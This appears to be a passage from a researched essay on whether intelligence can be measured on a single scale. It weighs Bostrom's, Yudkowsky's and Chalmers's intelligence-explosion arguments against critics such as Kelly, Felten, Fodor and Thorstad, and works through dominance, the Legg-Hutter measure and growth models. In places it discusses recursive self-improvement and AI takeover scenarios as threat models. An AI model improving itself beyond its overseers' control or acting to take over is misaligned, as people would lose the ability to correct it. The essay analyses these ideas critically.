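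Bostrom addresses the single scale directly in a note on page 273. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a February 2015 reply to Davis, quotes Bostrom's suggestion that one could instead "represent a cognitive ability profile as a hypersurface in a multidimensional space". A hypersurface is the counterpart of a surface in a space with more than three dimensions. It could show that a mind is strong in some abilities and weak in others, which a single scale could not. According to MIRI, Bostrom also calls one-dimensionality a simplifying assumption and describes his equations as "intended for illustration only".

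These statements answer the charge that Bostrom believes intelligence is one quantity, but not Davis's complaint, which is that the argument relies on that simplification. The disclaimer about dimensions is also in an endnote, while the main text has a growth equation with intelligence as one variable and a picture of minds along a line, so readers had some reason to think he meant a single scale.

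### From the village idiot to Einstein

The picture came from Yudkowsky's lectures. His essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes two versions. The first shows the scale of intelligence in everyday life, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. The second, which he thinks people need when they discuss AI, places mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein near the left of a line that continues far to the right, with the last two almost touching.

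Yudkowsky argues that people tend to see enormous differences in intelligence between humans because they deal socially only with other humans. He says Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps a few genetic "engine tweaks" between them, while a chimp's brain differs from both far more. He concludes that human ability occupies a narrow band, and he sees no reason for machines to stop inside it.

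Yudkowsky recalls that Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected to the diagram at a conference in 2006, saying that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky, who had expected to find planet-sized computers at that end of the line, was speechless. He concedes in the essay that he got the computers from science fiction, which is not evidence.

Hofstadter's reaction was reasonable, because the answer depends on what the line measures. Yudkowsky says the distance between the two men is tiny "in the space of brain designs", but the drawing presents it as a distance in intelligence. A small change in a design can make a large difference to what it does, just as one loose wire can stop a car. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias noted that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. In a wide enough range of brain designs, the mouse is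 close to Einstein too. In the same discussion, another reader rejected "the idea of intelligence as a scalar value".

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) argues that the gap between a mouse and a chimp is much larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein by any objective standard, such as the evolutionary work involved, the number of neurons, brain structure or performance on various tasks. The first three standards measure how brains are made, so they have the same problem as comparing brain designs. Performance is the relevant standard, but the comparison depends on the task. The range among humans is narrow for language, since almost any adult can hold a conversation and no chimp can, but very wide for original work in physics, which most people never do.

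The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) shows the danger of reading too much into the spacing. It explains the speed of AI progress with an imaginary IQ scale on which rats score 10, chimps 30, the village idiot 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. The FAQ warns in capital letters that IQ does not work this way. The village idiot is 50 points above a rat and 140 below Einstein, so most of the scale lies inside the human range, as in the everyday picture that Yudkowsky wanted to correct. The FAQ and the lecture agree on the order of the minds but differ widely on the distances, and neither includes a measurement that could settle which spacing is right.

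### How long would the crossing take?

The spacing along the line matters more in Bostrom's book. It would hardly matter if the line showed only that human ability is not the ceiling, but Bostrom redraws the line on page 70, in the chapter about how fast an intelligence explosion would be, under the cautious heading "A less anthropomorphic scale?" In the caption, he predicts that building a machine as smart as the village idiot will almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human.

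Davis objects to this step because a small gap need not be quick to cross, and he is right. The time it takes depends on speed as well as distance, and the line doesn't show speed. Engineers may also find the last small stretch the hardest.

Chess is a case in Davis's favour. The first program to play complete games appeared in 1957, and ten years later a program beat an amateur in a tournament. It took another thirty years for a machine, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat the world champion in a match. Crossing the human range took about three times as long as reaching it. But chess is only one skill, and people made all of the improvements, whereas Bostrom is discussing machines that would do much of the work of improving themselves.

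Davis is less convincing when he gives scientists' poor understanding of Einstein's gifts as a reason to expect a slow crossing. It would slow engineers who had to understand a mental process before they could build it. But modern AI systems acquire most of their abilities through training, often without anyone understanding how they work, so a poor understanding of Einstein's gifts need not be much of an obstacle.

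MIRI gives a different reply, arguing that if one generation of random genetic recombination can produce an Einstein, engineers who can plan should be able to do much more. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the difference in design is small, but it is weaker evidence that the difference is easy to find. Well over a billion people were alive when Einstein was born, and the same random process gave almost none of them his ability. An AI developer might also need very many attempts, and how long they took would depend on the resources each one required.

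Yudkowsky put little weight on the line as a forecast. In the *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapter, he imagines AI creeping steadily past the mouse and the chimp, with everyone still calling it dumb, and then passing from below the village idiot to beyond Einstein in about a month. He says he doesn't find this exact scenario plausible, mainly because he expects that an AI able to rewrite itself would speed up rather than creep along steadily. He uses the line to explain why observers might be surprised, and his main reason for thinking that progress would be fast is self-improvement.

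Bostrom's argument also depends on self-improvement. Without it, his caption is a guess about how hard an engineering problem is. His definition of superintelligence, his three forms of it and his account of what such a system could do do not rely on the line in the drawing.

### The texts side by side

| Text | Definition | One scale or many abilities? | Does a scale carry the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
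| Good (1965) | A machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities | Many abilities | No. Skill at designing machines does |
| Vinge (1993) | None. He writes of "greater than human intelligence" | A ranking, with speed separate from quality | Partly. He expects each mind to create a more intelligent one |
| Yudkowsky, chapter (2006 draft) | The capacity to handle a wide range of mental tasks | Many abilities under one name, plus the line | No. The line illustrates, and self-improvement carries the forecast |
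| Yudkowsky, blog post (2008) | Optimisation power divided by resources, across domains | One number for each task and resource, with no rule for a total | The post offers a definition, not a forecast |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) | Efficient optimisation across domains | As in Yudkowsky's post | No. They rely on particular advantages of machines, such as easy copying |
| Bostrom (2014) | An intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest | Many abilities in the definition, one variable in the equation and the line | Not for what a superintelligence is. The line does support his claim about how fast one would arrive |

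## Can a machine be smarter than us if intelligence has many dimensions?

In his essay on The Technium, Kelly argues in one sentence that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "meaningless". The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that this inference is "not correct". He left open whether machine intelligence has one dimension or many.

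Felten's example was baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, and hit both accurately and hard. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at each of these skills, and so is far better at the job, however the skills are weighted against each other.

A reader objected in the comments that everyone knows the component skills of a center fielder and can measure them objectively, and asked whether anyone understands intelligence that well. The objection is fair against any claim about all of intelligence, since nobody has a complete list of its parts, but it is weaker against a claim about a stated list of abilities.

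### Dominance

Researchers who study choices with several competing goals call the relation in Felten's example dominance. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) defines one option as dominating another if it is no worse on any objective and strictly better on at least one. When we compare two minds, the objectives are their capabilities.

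Suppose there are only three abilities, and humans score 5 in each:

| | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Average, equal weights | Average, third ability weighted 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Machine A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.3 |
| Machine B | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 3.4 |

Machine A dominates humans, so it scores higher on any overall measure that rises with each ability. The human scores can be changed into A's one at a time, from (5, 5, 5) to (9, 5, 5), then (9, 8, 5), then (9, 8, 7). Each step raises one ability and leaves the others unchanged, so any such measure goes up at each step.

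The comparison requires only an ordinal scale for each ability, not units. If someone rescored A as (900, 8, 5.1), it would still dominate, because it would still rank higher in every column. But dominance doesn't show how large the lead is. A machine that scored 5.1 in everything would also dominate humans, though nobody would call it a superintelligence.

Machine B's rank depends on how the abilities are weighted. If the first two count equally, the leader changes when the third ability's share of the weight passes about 57 percent. The ranking also depends on the formula. Multiplying the three scores gives B 162 and humans 125, but ranking minds by their weakest ability puts B last.

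So Kelly is right about B and wrong about A. If intelligence has many dimensions, some pairs of minds can't be ranked overall, but others can. "Smarter" still has a meaning, just as "ancestor" does even though neither of two cousins is the other's ancestor.

### How often one mind dominates another

The critics' best reply is that cases like A hardly ever occur once the list of abilities gets long. Allmendinger and colleagues calculate the chance that one option dominates the other when two are picked at random, with independent objectives and no ties. One of the two must lead on the first objective, and it then has a one in two chance of leading on each of the others. With *m* objectives, the chance that either dominates the other is therefore 1/2^(m−1), which is one in four for three objectives, one in 512 for ten and about one in 524,000 for twenty. In their artificial test problems, more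 than 99 percent of the options were not dominated by any other once there were twenty objectives.

A very capable machine is more likely than a randomly chosen one to beat humans at any given ability, but it could still be unlikely to beat them at every one. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of beating humans at each of 50 abilities, and the chances are independent. Its chance of leading in all 50 is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5 percent. Even with a 99 percent chance at each ability, its chance of leading in all of them is only about 60 percent.

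The list of abilities can also always grow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no definitive way to count the dimensions of intelligence, and they expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from brains. A machine that beats people at every ability on the list loses that dominance if we add one skill, however obscure, at which people do better, and adding more abilities can't restore it.

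But dominance allows ties, and there are some problems that nobody can solve well. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the example of missing data. Recent American election polls often get answers from fewer than 2 percent of the people they approach. Polling more people at the same response rate won't reveal how the rest would vote. Only a different kind of data, or an assumption about the people who didn't answer, can help. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI will outperform people at such problems. If they are right, and machines and people do equally well on these problems, a machine could still dominate.

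The larger weakness is the assumption of independence. If the 50 abilities always rose and fell together, the machine's chance of leading in all of them would be 90 percent rather than 0.5 percent. Positive correlations make dominance more common, and negative ones make it rarer still. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who expanded Kelly's argument on his blog, expects mostly negative ones. He pictures the aspects of cognition as linked sliders, where pushing one up tends to pull others down. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to both, points out that in most people mental abilities go together. It adds that organic brains devote much of their competence to staying alive as animals, which a machine could trade away for something more useful. The first point is weak evidence about machines, since correlations among people need not hold for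 them. The second is better, because it explains how a machine could face real trade-offs and still beat us at every ability on a list that matters to us.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove an extreme version of the critics' point in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They show that, across all environments a computer could simulate, no policy (a rule for choosing actions) dominates any other, meaning that it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If a brilliant policy does better than a stupid one in some environment, the two must at some point choose different actions. Another environment gives full reward from that point on if the stupid policy's action is chosen, and none otherwise. The stupid policy does better there, so the brilliant one doesn't dominate it.

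This is the strongest form of the objection, but it proves too much. If being smarter required doing at least as well on every possible task, a great scientist would be no smarter than a program that always presses the same button. People evidently mean something less demanding when they call one mind smarter than another.

### Which worrying conclusions need dominance?

If Kelly is right that squirrels have a better memory for acorns than people do, humans don't surpass squirrels on every dimension of intelligence. The blog reply notes that on his view nobody could call a person smarter than a squirrel either, and argues that this is not reassuring. People can still cut down a squirrel's tree, even if the squirrel has the better memory.

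Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a machine to outperform humans in "virtually all domains of interest", not in every one. On the assumptions that gave the machine a 0.5 percent chance of leading in all 50 abilities, it would lead in 45 on average and have about a 99 percent chance of leading in at least 40. These figures don't measure whether it would lead by enough to meet the definition.

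A comparison can also be reasonable when neither side is at least as good at everything. Suppose machine B improved its third score from 2 to 4. It would still be worse than humans at that ability, but humans would score higher overall only if the ability had more than 80 percent of the weight. Anyone who thinks that no single ability deserves that much weight can call the machine smarter without settling on exact weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this kind of judgement when they grant that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

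Whether B is dangerous depends on what its third ability is. A low score for remembering acorns hardly matters, but a score of 2 for predicting what human opponents will do might ruin any plan that B made against them. *There are no free lunches* proposes counting only the skills that help an agent predict and influence the world, though it concedes that nobody knows very well which skills those are. This is still a choice of weights, but a less arbitrary one, because people who disagree about which skills decide a contest can look for evidence.

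The conclusion that people would have nothing left to do better than machines comes closest to needing dominance, because a single remaining human advantage would refute it. That advantage could be valuable if machines depended on it. But the conclusion doesn't require one machine to do everything better than us. If another machine scores 2, 2 and 9 alongside B's 9, 9 and 2, neither dominates humans, but an employer who owns both can assign each task to the better one and get 9 in every column. Kelly's prediction that no one entity will do everything better than us could therefore be true even if a collection of machines does.

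If intelligence has no single scale, a forecast of the year in which AI becomes "smarter than humans" has to specify which abilities count and in how many of them AI must surpass people. Felten expects machines to pass people gradually, in one dimension after another, rather than on a particular date. He thinks each will be better at some things for a long time, as has already been the case for years.

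### Weighting every possible task

Anyone who wants a complete ranking has to choose weights. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to choose them in a principled way, using a formal version of the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" that MIRI later took as its starting point. In their set-up, an agent takes actions, and an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or an exam, responds with observations and rewards. They use rewards because the tester can't assume that the agent understands instructions, which is also why animal trainers use food.

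The agent's score is a weighted sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many, so they give simpler ones more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts for about a millionth as much.

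The score can't exceed 1, for two reasons. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. The weights also can't add up to more than 1, because the programs that describe the environments belong to a code in which no program is the beginning of another. If one program is 0, every other program must start with 1, which limits the number of short programs. Suppose there are only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits, which gives them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that receives rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.4 scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05, or 0.75. A perfect agent would score 0.875. In the full version, no agent reaches 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does.

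This measure puts intelligence on a single scale with an upper limit. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the best expected reward.

Because every environment has some weight, an agent that dominated another would always score higher. The formula also ranks pairs in which neither agent dominates, and some of those rankings are surprising. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it is superb in one environment with a tiny weight and useless elsewhere. A crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards beats it. Legg and Hutter aren't sure that people would do very well either. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from human senses, and they wonder whether some machine-learning algorithms might score higher than people.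 A test on which a simple program might beat a person doesn't measure what most people fear in a superintelligence.

The argument for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests reward its use. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the next. But Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and think people differ enormously over what "simple" means.

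That second complaint has an exact mathematical version. The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in or, more precisely, on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

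Eight years later, Hutter and Jan Leike showed how bad the effect could be without such a restriction. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. They set it up so that the action AIXI would choose leads to none, then pick a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible on the original machine, now scores close to 0. They can use similar methods to bring any computable policy, including one that does nothing, close to the top score. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

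They also call their trick machines unnatural, and nobody would use one in practice. But ruling such machines out requires a definition of a natural machine, and the attempts they review have failed. Until somebody finds a reason to prefer one reference machine, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that every formula has a rival about as plausible therefore applies to the most principled formula available. The measure also has a practical problem. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a computer can approach the true score but never finish calculating it.

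### Supersized machines

On April Fools' Day 2017, Garfinkel, Brundage and seven colleagues published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody of arguments against superintelligence. They offer seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. In the second, they argue that "larger" is meaningless because it might refer to height, volume, weight or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". They conclude that, with so many metrics and no agreement on one, any future machine will surely be larger than people on some and smaller on others. They concede in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

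The parody came before Kelly's essay, though it fits the essay so well that it looks like a reply. The *Wired* version of the essay, *The AI Cargo Cult*, is dated 25 April 2017. Kelly lists Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the parody, among the prominent people who believe in an AI takeover.

The parody disposes of the step from "there is no agreed measure" to "there is no such thing as more". A container ship is taller, wider, heavier and bulkier than a person, so it is larger whichever measure anyone prefers. This is Felten's point about center fielders. Three of the other mock proofs expose bad arguments of different kinds:

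- **Ignorance.** Biologists can't fully explain how a human body grows, so engineers will never build anything bigger. Shipbuilders got by without the explanation.
- **Psychology.** Evolution gave people a fear of large things, so the fear is groundless. Where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true, and Pinker's comparison of takeover fears to the Great Chain of Being has the same limitation when it stands alone.
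- **Teamwork.** A person and a machine together are always larger than the machine. That is true, but the machine may still be larger than the person.

The parody can't show that a machine will outperform people at most mental tasks. Ships are obviously bigger than sailors, and measures of size tend to rise together, since a ship built to twice the length, width and height is also heavier. Kelly claims that mental abilities don't behave like this because they involve trade-offs, and the parody doesn't address his claim. It also doesn't address the more modest view that superintelligence is possible but a long way off. Garfinkel and colleagues say in a footnote that many of the academics who worry about superintelligence accept this view.

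The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2023), in *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, calls the jokes clever but says they depend on intelligence and mass being the same sort of thing. Mass has a simple definition that doesn't refer to any particular organism or machine, but nobody has found such a definition of intelligence that matches how people use the word. He suggests that intelligence might instead be like colour, a mixture of components that each have a maximum, or like movement in a direction, where going north rules out going south. It might also be like funniness. Most people agree that some people are funnier than others, but if the funniest joke anyone has heard is a 10, it is hard to imagine one that scores 100.

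Togelius concludes that the idea of intelligence as an unbounded number, independent of any organism, is very questionable. His comparisons are much weaker evidence against the idea that one mind can be smarter than another. For example, a comedian who gets more laughs than an amateur from every audience is funnier, even if there is no unit of funniness.

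## Does the intelligence explosion argument need a single number?

Bostrom builds his case for a rapid rise from human-level to superhuman AI around an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In symbols, dI/dt = O/R. Optimisation power (O) is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Yudkowsky uses the same name for a different quantity, measured in bits. Recalcitrance (R) is how hard the system is to improve.

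*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, calls the equation "true by definition". However much a year's work improves a system, some value of recalcitrance will make the two sides equal. The forecast therefore comes from assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance change as the system gets smarter.

The single scale matters more in the equations that Davis criticised than anywhere else in Bostrom's book, because a profile of fifty capabilities has fifty rates of change rather than one.

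### What the equation predicts

Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, and doubling its intelligence doubles its optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays constant, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI, where k is a constant. Starting from a level I₀, the solution is I = I₀e^(kt). Intelligence then grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest, and doubles every 0.69/k years.

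If recalcitrance instead falls in proportion to 1/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI². Then 1/I starts at 1/I₀, falls at the constant rate k, and reaches zero at t = 1/(k·I₀), when I becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

Recalcitrance could also rise. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers a system that makes the easy improvements first and then has to search harder for each new one. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and intelligence ends up growing at a constant rate. Bostrom does mention rising recalcitrance, although Benthall writes that he does not. Bostrom thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if the rise were moderate and optimisation power grew quickly enough.

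The table starts each case at 1, with k = 0.5 per year:

| Recalcitrance | Equation | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.95 | Adds 0.5 every year |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = 0.5I | 1.65 | 2.6 | Doubles every 1.4 years |
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | dI/dt = 0.5I² | 2 | 20 | Infinite at 2 years |

Bostrom's best-known example resembles the last row. He supposes that people put a constant effort, c, into improving an AI, and that its intelligence doubles every 18 months. Constant effort produces this exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Eventually the AI reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, where it contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does. From then on, dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence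 becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover, exactly the time people alone would have needed for one more doubling.

Bostrom doesn't expect that to happen. He writes that physical limits would interfere, if nothing else did sooner, and that the equations are only illustrations. He makes the more modest claim that once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, the feedback strongly tends to make progress faster than it would otherwise be.

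He does give reasons to expect low recalcitrance. A project could buy more computers, for example, or its AI could suddenly learn a great deal by reading the internet. A commenter on the reading-group guide asked why a machine that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. The objection was a good one, because developers now train language models on huge amounts of online text long before the models reach human level at most tasks, so that source of improvement is already in use before a machine reaches human level.

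The shape of the curve also depends on the units, since exponential growth becomes steady growth on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers concedes that if the explosion argument works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive judgements about intelligence. Hyperbolic growth is still explosive on a logarithmic scale, because the quantity and its logarithm both become infinite at the same finite time.

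MIRI was not quite accurate when it told Davis that Bostrom was careful to call one-dimensionality a simplification when he wrote out the equations. Bostrom's note about dimensions belongs to his drawing of the mouse, the village idiot and Einstein, and his caveat beside the equations concerns the shape of the recalcitrance curve. A better defence is another of his notes, which says that the most relevant ability of an early self-improving AI is its skill at the design work that improves it. If I stands for that skill alone, the equation does not need a measure of total intelligence, though it then predicts growth only in that skill.

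### Three meanings and a theory of betterness

In 2018 James Fodor published a five-part critique of Bostrom's book, in which he argued that Bostrom shifts between three meanings of "intelligence":

| Meaning | What Bostrom needs it for, according to Fodor |
|---|---|
| The ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do | AI will be better than people at designing AI, and at hacking, strategy and persuasion |
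| A measurable quantity with one dimension | Intelligence will grow at a rate that depends on its current level |
| Skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end | A very intelligent machine could still have an absurd goal, such as making paperclips |

Fodor thinks the shift defeats the argument because no single meaning of "intelligence" makes all of Bostrom's conclusions plausible. If intelligence is a collection of many abilities, the equation has no single variable for it, and he considers a quick takeoff highly unlikely. If it is a single quantity, a quick takeoff is likely, but a machine could then have a lot of it and pass IQ tests easily while being useless at building better AIs.

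Bostrom shifts from defining superintelligence domain by domain to writing an equation with one variable. A reader replied to Fodor that the shift was irrelevant, since an AI could improve several variables at once. Fodor answered that the argument for self-sustaining growth would then be much weaker.

Both have a point. Equations can link many variables, as ecologists do when they model how the numbers of foxes and rabbits affect each other. So Fodor is wrong that a collection of abilities leaves nothing to calculate with. But each link between two abilities is then an assumption that someone has to defend, whereas people who use a single variable can leave those assumptions unstated.

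The economist Robin Hanson had already made a similar objection as a joke. In *The Betterness Explosion*, he imagines someone who discovers the basics of a theory of betterness and uses it to improve his health, wealth and jokes, as well as the theory itself. After a few rounds he is so much better at everything that he can take over the world. Nobody worries about this, because betterness is a label for many different things that people want. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is much the same, so making something broadly smarter requires improving a wide range of capabilities, which generally can't be done quickly.

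Hanson allows one exception. If a drug has left someone barely able to think, stopping the drug can restore many abilities at once. The exception may be wider than he suggests, because a shortage of memory or computing power can also hold back many of a machine's abilities, and relieving it would help them all.

His joke also leaves Good's original argument largely intact. Good needed machines to improve at a fairly specific skill, designing machines. Improving that skill leads directly to better machine designers, whereas telling better jokes does nothing for a theory of betterness. The objection is much stronger against the next step, from a machine that is brilliant at designing machines to one that is brilliant at everything.

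### Chalmers takes intelligence out

Chalmers separates those two steps. In a section of his 2010 paper titled "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", he replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is a self-amplifying capacity, and his example is programming ability. H is a capacity people care about, which could be the ability to do science.

He then needs three premises:

1. People can create a system with more G than they have.
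2. If one system has more G than another, its ability to create systems with G is greater by at least the same proportion.
3. A large enough increase in G will produce any given level of H.

To state the second premise exactly, Chalmers defines G′(x) as the highest level of G in any system that x is able to create. For any two systems a and b in the line of descent, if G(a) is greater than G(b), then

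G′(a) ÷ G′(b) ≥ G(a) ÷ G(b)

Chalmers calls this strict tracking. Suppose the best programmer that people can build has 10 percent more G than they have. By the second premise, that system can build a successor at least 10 percent better than the best that people can build, and so at least 10 percent better than itself. Each successor can do the same. After n generations, G is at least 1.1ⁿ times its starting level, which is more than a hundred times that level by the 49th generation. By the third premise, H rises too. The conclusion holds only if there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's term for anything that stops the systems from using their abilities, such as a war or a decision not to build a successor.

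The argument requires a number, but not a total for intelligence. The second premise compares ratios, so G needs a ratio scale. A ranking would not be enough, because a series of ever-better programmers could score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on without ever reaching 2. Chalmers has replaced a scale for minds with a scale for one skill, which is much easier to supply. For example, an employer could measure a system's programming ability by how many weeks of a skilled engineer's work it completes in one week. The third premise doesn't use ratios in H, so a ranking of scientific ability would be enough.

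The second premise is the one most likely to fail. In Chalmers's own example of failure, a 10 percent improvement leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. G then rises from 1 to 1.1, 1.155 and 1.184, and never gets past about 1.21. A slower decline in the gains also stops the explosion. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, starting from 10 percent, G levels off near 2.65.

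An explosion can fail to happen even if G has no ceiling. Suppose each generation's gain is 10 percent divided by the generation's number, so the gains are 10 percent, 5 percent, about 3.3 percent and so on. G can eventually pass any level, but reaching a hundred times its starting value would take about 60 quintillion generations.

The number of generations also doesn't determine how long they take. 49 generations would take about half a century if each took a year, but less than a year if each took a week. Chalmers needs a separate premise, that AIs will run on much faster hardware than brains, to conclude that superintelligence would come soon.

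Chalmers weakens his requirements. Strict tracking need hold only for some type of system that people can build, not for every possible mind, and only for as many generations as it takes to get far beyond human level. The system with a high level of G also doesn't have to be good at H itself, as long as it can build something that is. For example, a superb programmer with no social skills might write a program that negotiates superbly. He still treats the strength of these correlations as an open question, and finds an explosion in the ability to do science more plausible than one in the ability to be happy.

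MIRI finds this version more plausible than Bostrom's. Its reply to Davis suggests that programming ability could itself be split, for example into skill at finding possible programs and skill at testing them. The second premise would then have to hold for the combination. If testing improved more slowly than finding, the machine would accumulate untested programs.

### When science lags behind coding

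A model with two abilities shows how much depends on the link between G and H. Coding, C, starts at 1 and improves itself, with time measured in years:

dC/dt = 0.5C

Science, S, also starts at 1. In the first version, better coding always helps it:

dS/dt = 0.1C

In the second version, science also needs experiments, and the laboratories can keep up only until coding reaches 2. Any further improvement in coding is no use to them:

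dS/dt = 0.1 × min(C, 2)

| | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, in both versions | 1 | 12.2 | 148 |
| Science, helped by all of the coding | 1 | 3.2 | 30.5 |
| Science, capped by experiments | 1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

In the second version, coding reaches 2 after about 1.4 years, when science is at 1.2. Science then gains 0.2 a year, however good the coding becomes. The numbers are invented, but coding explodes in the same way in both versions, so someone who measured only coding could not tell them apart.

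The capped version also shows a weakness in Chalmers's third premise. Science never stops rising, so it reaches any given level once coding has risen enough, as the premise requires. But science takes about 45 years to reach 10, and by then coding has risen roughly seven-billion-fold. Chalmers writes that H (here, science) "will explode with" G (coding), but his premise guarantees only that H will eventually reach any given level. For H to explode too, it would have to rise much more closely in step with G.

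A defender could reply that very good programmers would speed up laboratory work too, perhaps by writing simulations that replace some experiments or designing robots that run the rest faster. The cap would then rise as coding improved, and science could follow the first version. Whether that is realistic depends on the science. A simulation can replace many tests of an aircraft wing, but nobody can simulate the ten-year effects of a drug without already having a very good model of the body.

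### Thorstad's case against the growth

Most of the critics discussed so far object to the idea of intelligence behind the argument. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects instead to the predicted growth in intelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He accepts in a footnote that someone might restate the hypothesis without general intelligence, as Chalmers tried to do, but most of his objections would also apply to growth in programming ability.

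He first points out that the predicted growth is extreme. Intelligence that grew by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Hyperbolic growth is faster still, and people have been misled before by data that seemed to follow such a curve. For example, a well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

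Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry put far more money and labour into research as research productivity fell eighteenfold.

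This is good evidence that recalcitrance rises, but it does not settle whether an explosion would fizzle out. In a feedback loop, the research effort rises too. Suppose that each time AI's research ability doubles, so does the effort going into the next doubling, and that the first doubling takes a year. The result depends on how much more research each doubling needs than the last:

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
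|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months... | 3.8 years |
| Twice as much | 12 months every time | 10 years |
| Three times as much | 12 months, 18 months, 27 months... | 113 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, yet progress speeds up in the first. Thorstad's chip figures would belong in that row. The research needed for a doubling rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed roughly 15 percent more research than the last. But a computer with twice as many transistors may not do twice as much research. Thorstad's argument would be stronger if he had figures for AI research itself.

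He does argue that performance grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose only linearly. If that holds generally, exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

The choice of scale also matters to the critic's argument. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. So when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of winning against the same opponent rise exponentially. Neither the rating nor the odds is the true amount of chess ability. The weather forecasts are better evidence for Thorstad, because each extra day of accurate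 forecasting is a fixed and useful amount.

Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure of performance that does grow exponentially, and says nobody has. There is now a candidate, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites. The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that AI models can complete in half of their attempts. METR has found that this length grows exponentially, doubling in less than a year. Hours have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that the length has doubled. But the measure covers only one kind of work, and rapid growth on it does not show that AI's own contribution is the cause, because developers have also been spending far more on computers and staff.

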